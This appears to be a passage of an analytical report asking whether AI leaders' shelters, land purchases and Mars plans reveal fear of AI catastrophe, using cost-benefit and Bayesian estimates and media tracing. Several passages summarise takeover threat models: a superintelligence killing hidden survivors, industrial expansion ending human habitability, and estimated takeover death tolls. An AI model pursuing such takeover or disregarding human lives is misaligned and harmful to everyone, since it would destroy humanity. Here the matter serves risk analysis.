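Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would leave no survivors. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

A superintelligence would also have a reason to look for people in hiding, because they might one day build a rival AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that taking people apart for raw materials sounds much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop them from building one.

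Someone living far from anything the AI needed might escape its notice at first. The forum discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet* includes a suggestion that bunkers probably won't work, but a person with stone tools in a remote forest might last for some time. On this view, a bunker's generators and air filters are a drawback because they are signs of technology.

People who survived an AI's first attack could still be killed later by the growth of its industry. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that people in remote places might live through an initial nuclear or biological attack. But an AI with uncontested control could keep building factories and power stations until the Earth was too hot, too cold or too built over for people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its industry covers 0.01% of the world's land and doubles in size every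 year. It would cover all of the land in a little over 13 years, and a bunker with five years of food would not protect people from that.

This argument depends on the AI being completely indifferent to people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them from the AI's industrial growth. Sparing them would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources eventually available to the AI. The preference might come from training, or from a deal with someone else who cared about humans.

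Redwood's rough guess is that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die. The expected death toll is therefore

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

or about half of everyone alive. These guesses depend heavily on what the AI would want, and a reader who commented on the notes put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

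A shelter would do little to improve those odds. An AI that gave some weight to human lives would presumably spare many people without bunkers, and if it gave them no weight, a bunker would not protect people from its industry. But Redwood also expects deaths from the fight for control, including failed attempts by weaker systems. Hiding could help people survive during that fight, provided the AI that eventually won was willing to let them live.

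AI disasters that some people survive may be more likely than extinction, partly because killing everyone is harder, weaker systems come first, and people can already misuse them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a disaster causes extinction only if it spreads, overcomes attempts to stop it, and leaves no way to survive or recover, and that each of these steps needs its own evidence.

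Extinction isn't necessarily much less likely if an AI must take more steps to cause it, because an AI able to defeat every government might find the remaining survivors easy to deal with. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats as unsettled both whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. People who build shelters against AI are betting on particular answers to both questions.

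### Musk's case for Mars

Elon Musk has proposed the most distant refuge, Mars. Financial Advisor's *Elon Musk Takes On AI* carries a passage from Maureen Dowd's 2017 *Vanity Fair* article about a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, which Thiel later retold. In the canteen of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, Hassabis said he was developing superintelligence. Musk answered that this was one reason to colonise Mars, so that people would have a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis, amused, replied that AI would follow people there.

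In other accounts, Hassabis was the first to describe AI as a threat. In *The control key* (2023), a *Time* article that quotes Hassabis, Musk gives world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation as his reasons, and Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list. Gizmodo repeats a *New York Times* version in which Musk mentions overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis says the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow. It adds that this hadn't occurred to Musk, who invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

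These accounts imply different motives for Musk. In Dowd's version he already saw Mars as a refuge from AI, while in the other two he wanted a refuge from almost everything else, and Hassabis pointed out a danger he had missed. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, ten years before he met Hassabis, so general disaster preparation is the safer explanation for his original plan.

As protection against an asteroid or a war on Earth, the plan makes sense in principle. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives the benefit of a working colony as

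$$\Delta p = \Pr(E)\,q$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance that humanity dies out, $E$ is the permanent loss of everyone on Earth, and $q$ is the chance that the colony survives if that happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war or an asteroid has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth, and that the colony would survive 80% of the time. It then reduces the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points. If a hostile superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing the same, but the colony would survive only 1% of the time, the benefit is 0.1 points. The larger danger gives Musk less reason to go.

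Hassabis had good grounds for expecting $q$ to be low. Machines don't need air or food, so the journey is easier for them than for people. An AI might not need a rocket, since the colony would depend on computers and a radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* lists shared software among the things that could destroy both populations at once. The colony would also have to be finished before the disaster and able to survive without deliveries from Earth, and no such colony exists.

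### What the choice of refuge implies

Someone who believes that a superintelligence will kill everyone has no reason to buy a shelter against it, and Altman has said that his own supplies would not help in that case. They might still own a shelter because of wars or hurricanes, as their neighbours do. Owning one is therefore weak evidence of a belief in extinction by AI. It fits better with believing that AI might cause a severe plague or blackout that some people would survive.

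People often hold both beliefs, however. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone usually thinks it could also kill a tenth of the population, and might build a shelter for the smaller catastrophe while still fearing extinction. An owner might also reject Soares's argument and hope to be overlooked, or know that the odds of surviving are terrible and want to try anyway. The shelter would be a response to AI in each case, but it wouldn't show how likely its owner thought extinction was.

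## How far the cases should change an estimate

A refuge may suggest which disaster its owner has in mind, but it is weak evidence of how likely the owner thinks that disaster is, because protection can be worth buying against even a very small risk, especially for someone with billions of dollars.

### The smallest risk worth paying for

A person who thinks purely in terms of costs and benefits will prepare when

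$$p \times q \times V > C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a disaster during the life of the shelter, $q$ is the share of the danger that the shelter removes, $V$ is what survival is worth to the person in money, and $C$ is the cost. The smallest risk that justifies the purchase is therefore $C/(qV)$.

If a billionaire can build a shelter for $20 million, the shelter removes a fifth of the danger, and the owner values survival at $100 billion, then the shelter is worth building when the owner's chance of dying in a catastrophe is above 0.1%. That threshold is $20 million divided by $20 billion, which is a fifth of $100 billion. If a researcher can get the same reduction in danger for $10,000 and values survival at $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume a life is worth when they assess safety rules, the threshold is 0.5%.

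Both people should buy a shelter whether they think the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%, so an observer who sees only the shelter can't tell which they believe.

The result depends on the assumptions, particularly the value of survival. If the billionaire would pay only $1 billion to survive, the threshold rises to 10%, and the shelter becomes decent evidence of a high estimate. The result also depends on how well the shelter works. Against a hostile superintelligence, it might remove only 1% of the danger, which would raise the original thresholds to 2% for the billionaire and 10% for the researcher.

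An owner can also pass the threshold without fearing AI. Someone who sees a 1% chance of needing the $20 million shelter in a war, a pandemic or a hurricane is at ten times the threshold.

The decision not to buy land is just as hard to interpret. The early Anthropic employees who reportedly discussed buying remote land may have dropped the idea because they became less worried, or because they decided that it wouldn't help.

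Some AI workers have resigned, which can be a much bigger sacrifice for an engineer than a shelter is for a billionaire. Robert O'Callahan, a developer who left Google DeepMind, wrote in September 2026 that his team's ultimate goal was to make AI much cheaper and faster, and that he didn't think this was good for people at present. The Korea Daily reports that he also thought nobody could be certain that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Resigning doesn't require a high estimate of the risk either, since a person might refuse to work on something with a 5% chance of killing everyone. O'Callahan's explanation is better evidence of his beliefs than the size of his sacrifice.

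### What a purchase and a remark are worth

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular AI leader is seriously worried about an AI catastrophe, and then learns that the leader has a refuge. Assume that 60% of worried leaders prepare in this way, and 50% of unworried ones. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2, and the new odds are

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 1.2 \approx 0.51$$

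which is a probability of about 34%. The observer has learned very little.

Suppose instead that the leader makes a remark about AI that a worried person would be ten times as likely to make as an unworried one. The same starting odds then rise to about 4.3 to 1, or a probability of 81%. A clear remark about AI can therefore be much stronger evidence of worry than owning a large estate.

These percentages are invented, though the 50% is close to Hoffman's 2017 guess about billionaires. If only 10% of unworried leaders had a refuge, the ratio would be 6 and the observer's estimate would rise to 72%. Nobody has measured how common refuges are among unworried leaders, so people can reasonably disagree about how strong the evidence is.

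Zuckerberg's shelter and Thiel's land in New Zealand seem closest to the first example. Rich people outside AI companies buy similar things, and neither man has said that AI was his reason. Even an unusual feature may not distinguish buyers who fear AI from those who don't. Rushkoff's *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* describes his meeting with five men, at least two of them billionaires, who asked whether a shelter should have its own air supply and whether biological warfare was a greater threat than global warming. A private air supply would be useful against a virus designed with AI, but these men apparently wanted one without AI in mind.

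Altman's supplies are also weak evidence. His 2015 blog post about superhuman machines is stronger evidence, like the remark in the second example. An observer whose estimate had risen to 81% after reading the post would raise it only to about 84% on learning about the gas masks.

Henry's account is at least as informative as the remark, because he gave AI as his reason and put a number on the risk.

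Sutskever's bunker proposal is strong evidence that he expected governments to fight over AGI. The likelihood ratio for fear of the AI itself may be close to 1, meaning he would have been about as likely to make the proposal without that fear.

The Anthropic conversations are more informative than Thiel's farm because their reported purpose was specific to AI. But it isn't clear how many employees took part or how serious each of them was, so the conversations reveal less about any one person than Henry's interview does.

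### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If alarm at the new generation of AI led people to prepare, the preparations should mostly come after that date.

| Date | Purchase, plan or remark | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Thiel becomes a New Zealand citizen and buys a house there | The country fits his view of the future |
| 2014 | Zuckerberg buys his first land on Kauai | His family liked the island |
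| 2015 | Thiel buys a farm near Wānaka | None at the time |
| 2016 | Altman describes his supplies and land | A virus, AI or nuclear war |
| Before November 2022 | FTX memo proposes a shelter on Nauru | An event that kills at least half of humanity |
| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI releases ChatGPT** | |
| Summer 2023 | Sutskever talks about a bunker | Governments would want AGI |
| December 2023 | WIRED reveals plans for Zuckerberg's shelter | He later calls it a little shelter, like a basement |
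| July 2025 | Altman says he should build a good bunker | Bombs, "not because of AI" |
| 2025 | Henry describes his tent | A pathogen made with AI |
| September 2026 | Reports that Anthropic employees considered land | AI going wrong |

Thiel and Zuckerberg began their large purchases at least seven years before ChatGPT's release, too early for its success to have caused them. Zuckerberg's shelter is harder to date, because WIRED's report gives only the latest possible date for the plans.

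Most of the preparations with a reason specific to AI are in the lower half of the table, which is some evidence that insiders have begun to prepare for AI itself. But the Anthropic discussions may have taken place in 2021 or 2022, and Sutskever never built his bunker. A tent is the only physical preparation in the table that someone began after ChatGPT's release and explained by fear of AI.

ChatGPT's release is also only a rough guide to when people who already knew the technology might have become afraid of it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, its much stronger successor, in August 2022. Altman had been writing about the danger since 2015, and Thiel had funded research on it since 2006. The dates therefore make it less likely that modern chatbots frightened these two men into buying refuges, but they can't rule out an older fear of AI.

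It would be much stronger evidence if a leader with no earlier interest in a refuge bought one soon after an alarming test inside the company, but nobody has documented such a case.

### Whether more people are buying shelters

News stories often report growing demand. *Миллиардеры из Кремниевой долины строят бункеры на случай апокалипсиса* (2026), from the Russian state news site Vesti.ru, repeats a claim by the German newspaper Bild that demand for protected shelters has risen in recent years, but gives no figures. *THE BUNKER CLASS* (2026), by the American blogger Stacy, describes a "documented, global, accelerating industry", but its first evidence is a guess Hoffman made in 2017. Stacy omits the date, and a single old estimate can't show that the industry is accelerating.

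Companies that sell shelters know how many they have sold, but they benefit when people think everyone else is buying. That belief may lead frightened customers to order sooner, and rich customers may like to hear that other billionaires have ordered. The companies' sales figures would be more useful if they included cancelled orders and earlier years, and if an outsider had checked them. Even then, a firm could grow quickly by taking customers from its rivals while the market stayed the same size.

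There seem to be no independent figures on whether sales rose after the release of ChatGPT. A rise would be hard to attribute to AI because Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months before the release and the world was still recovering from Covid. In FEMA's surveys, the share of American adults who had recently worked on their emergency supplies rose by 15 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became famous during the same period, but few people would argue that it caused that increase.

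Knowing what buyers fear would help separate these explanations, but only if reporters asked them about it in detail. A feature in The Independent on large bunkers, for example, mentions billionaires' fears of a pandemic or an uprising, and AI could play a part in either.

A better study would compare people who work on AI with equally rich people who don't, before and after November 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of AI executives with a refuge rose from 30% to 45%, while the share of hedge-fund managers with one rose from 30% to 40%. Worries shared by both groups would probably explain ten of the AI executives' fifteen percentage points. The other five might be due to worry about AI, or to some other difference between the groups, such as AI executives' wealth growing faster.

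### How Altman's list became a store for an AI disaster

People associate Altman's list with AI much more than they did in 2016, though the list hasn't changed. In the passage SFist reprinted that year, he described an engineered virus first, then added hostile AI and nuclear war as other popular scenarios.

In November 2023, The Deep Dive published *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks*, whose full headline ends with "In Case AI Takes Over". The article quotes Altman's whole explanation, which also includes a virus and nuclear war, so a careful reader could see that the headline was too narrow.

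The timing helps explain the mistake. Altman had just returned to OpenAI after its board fired him. The article also cites a Reuters report that researchers had warned the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. In 2016 Altman was mostly known for helping startups, but by the time The Deep Dive looked at the old profile, he was one of the most famous people in AI, so it was easy to assume that the gas masks in his house were related to his job.

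Two years later, Harrison Dupré put the narrower purpose in the article itself, writing that Altman could turn to his stockpile in the event of "AI-inflicted armageddon". She quoted his list of supplies but left out the sentences just before it, in which he had named the virus and the nuclear war.

In November 2026 the German magazine Der Spiegel covered the subject, and Russian outlets summarised its article in different ways. Life.ru's *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026) keeps the date of Altman's interview and says that the disasters include some linked to the technology elite's own work. РБК's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026) says that Altman is stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine, as if he were doing so now. The page's title goes further, saying that Zuckerberg, Altman and Musk are preparing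 for a possible end of civilisation because of AI.

The list appeared again in December, in Vesti.ru's summary of the Bild article. The summary gives no date for the supplies and mentions gold, antibiotics, water, batteries, gas masks and weapons. It omits potassium iodide, which is useful only against radiation. Whoever dropped it may have just wanted a shorter list, but the omission removes the best clue that Altman was also thinking about nuclear war.

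### A few facts in many articles

Later reporting also repeats the other cases. Harrison Dupré wrote in October 2025, citing the BBC, that AI seemed to be making some billionaires more paranoid than ever. Her examples were Thiel's citizenship (public since 2017), Altman's 2016 list, WIRED's 2023 report on Zuckerberg, and Sutskever's remark from the same year. None describes a leader buying or building anything in response to more recent AI. She also wrote that Thiel intended to flee to New Zealand if society collapsed, though he had sold his house there almost four years earlier.

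The BBC's article that same month also relied on Zuckerberg's underground rooms and Hoffman's guess. Judging by Life.ru's summary, Der Spiegel reused Zuckerberg's ranch, Altman's list and Thiel's foreign property. It added Musk's town of Starbase in Texas and his plans for Mars, and reported that AI companies are modelling a large cyberattack. The cyberattack report is more recent, but it concerns planning by companies and closely matches what Axios had reported in October.

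Reports often repeat Hoffman's guess without naming him, which makes it easy to mistake for new evidence. On 7 December 2026, RT en Español's *Búnkeres, islas y planes espaciales* (2026) cited Bild for his estimate that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires already have some protection. Vesti.ru, also using Bild that day, attributed the figure to "some estimates" and gave it as every second billionaire.

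Retellings can also drop details about the feared disaster. The men Rushkoff met used "the event" to mean several specific dangers, but RTÉ calls it an unnamed future disaster. Readers can easily assume that an unnamed disaster is whatever currently worries them, which in 2026 is often AI.

Counting retellings as separate evidence can produce a large error. The Deep Dive, Harrison Dupré, Huxiu, Life.ru, РБК and Vesti.ru all mention Altman's supplies. Suppose that the supplies have a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a reader wrongly applies it once for each of the six articles. The combined ratio would be

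$$1.2^6 \approx 3.0$$

and a starting estimate of 30% would rise to 56%. The supplies should have raised it to 34%, however many articles mention them.

### Leaders without shelters

Journalists have little reason to write about an AI executive who has made no survival preparations. Nobody seems to have reported that Dario Amodei, who puts the chance of doom at 10% to 25%, or Demis Hassabis, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has a shelter. Either man may have a secret one. If they don't, they are evidence against the idea that fear of AI leads people to build shelters, but articles about bunkers rarely mention them.

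This selection makes examples easy to find whether or not fear of AI leads people to acquire refuges. Suppose 100 prominent leaders and investors in AI each have a 10% chance of owning a refuge for reasons unrelated to AI. If their decisions are independent, there is about a 99% chance that at least four own one, which is enough for a typical article. If fear of AI raised each person's chance to 30%, finding four would be almost certain. Four examples are therefore little evidence about whether fear of AI has tripled the number of refuges or had no effect.

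A writer can also make the list longer by including people who feared something other than AI. A Huxiu article about the AI elite's bunkers mentions Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager whose fear was political.

Dramatic statements go through a similar filter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention when many earlier warnings had not. The audience had changed more than the insiders' message, so a reader who first heard about the danger in September 2026 could easily make the mistake of thinking that insiders had suddenly become frightened.

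### The case that insiders are revealing something

A good argument for taking the preparations more seriously is that several insiders, including Sutskever, Henry and the Anthropic employees, have connected their plans to AI. Huxiu argues that worries about pandemics or social unrest drove Silicon Valley's earlier land purchases, whereas the AI industry's preparations are more targeted and urgent. If so, the wealthy preppers of 2017 are a poor comparison, because they were preparing for something else.

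Private behaviour may also be a better guide to what executives believe than their public statements. A chief executive has to consider investors, regulators and employees before discussing extinction, but can buy land without persuading anyone. Coxon told the BBC that people still working on AI are "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Companies evidently discuss some dangers they would rather not announce. After reports that executives were planning for a public revolt, Senator Bernie Sanders accused them of racing to build a technology they can't control, according to Common Dreams' *Alarm as AI Leaders Privately Weigh Scenarios of Post-Catastrophe Public 'Revolt'* (2026).

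If private behaviour revealed a hidden fear, it should look more alarming than what the same people say in public. At the AI companies it mostly doesn't, and a conversation about buying land is mild compared with the public statements. Besides Evan Hubinger, a second current Anthropic employee publicly supported parts of Coxon's account, according to Fortune. Coxon said on television that failing to slow AI soon carries "a strong chance" of ending humanity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that researchers still can't adequately understand or monitor their models, Huxiu reports.

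Zuckerberg's case is the only one in which a private act might reveal something new, because he sounds calm in public but has a large shelter. But hurricanes, threats against him and a general wish to be prepared explain the shelter fairly well, and nobody has produced a private remark in which he connects it to AI.

Many of the private fears are also about what other people might do. Sutskever worried about governments, and the executives were planning for an angry public. According to a review of Rushkoff's book in The Conversation, Hoffman and the investor Mark Cuban worried that people who lost their jobs to AI might form mobs and attack billionaires.

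Sutskever's bunker and the land that Anthropic's staff discussed were only talk, and people may exaggerate, joke, or try to fit in with worried colleagues even in private.

An act can also become a public message once reporters know about it. The Korea Daily says that some aides close to President Trump see Coxon's resignation as part of an effort by effective altruists to win strict regulation. That suspicion may well be unfair to him, since he gave up valuable shares. But because even a costly resignation can look like a tactic, a remark about gas masks that ends up in a magazine doesn't necessarily show what the speaker privately believes.

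Huxiu also complains of unfairness. Altman reportedly argued in October 2026 that society must tolerate some bad things, such as hacking and scams, to get the benefits of AI and keep people free to use it. The article contrasts this with the refuge he has prepared for himself, though his antibiotics and gas masks wouldn't protect him from scams. It is reasonable to object when the people who create a risk can afford better protection from it than everyone else. But the objection holds even if they think the risk is small, so it can't show that they think the risk is large.

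The private plans are most useful as evidence against the theory that warnings about AI are only marketing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of groups of sincerely worried employees would privately discuss buying land, compared with 2% of groups that only pretended to be worried. Such a discussion would then be 10 times as likely if the worry were sincere, so an accurate report of one should raise a 30% estimate of sincerity to 81%. But sincerely worried employees could have the same conversation whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 70%.
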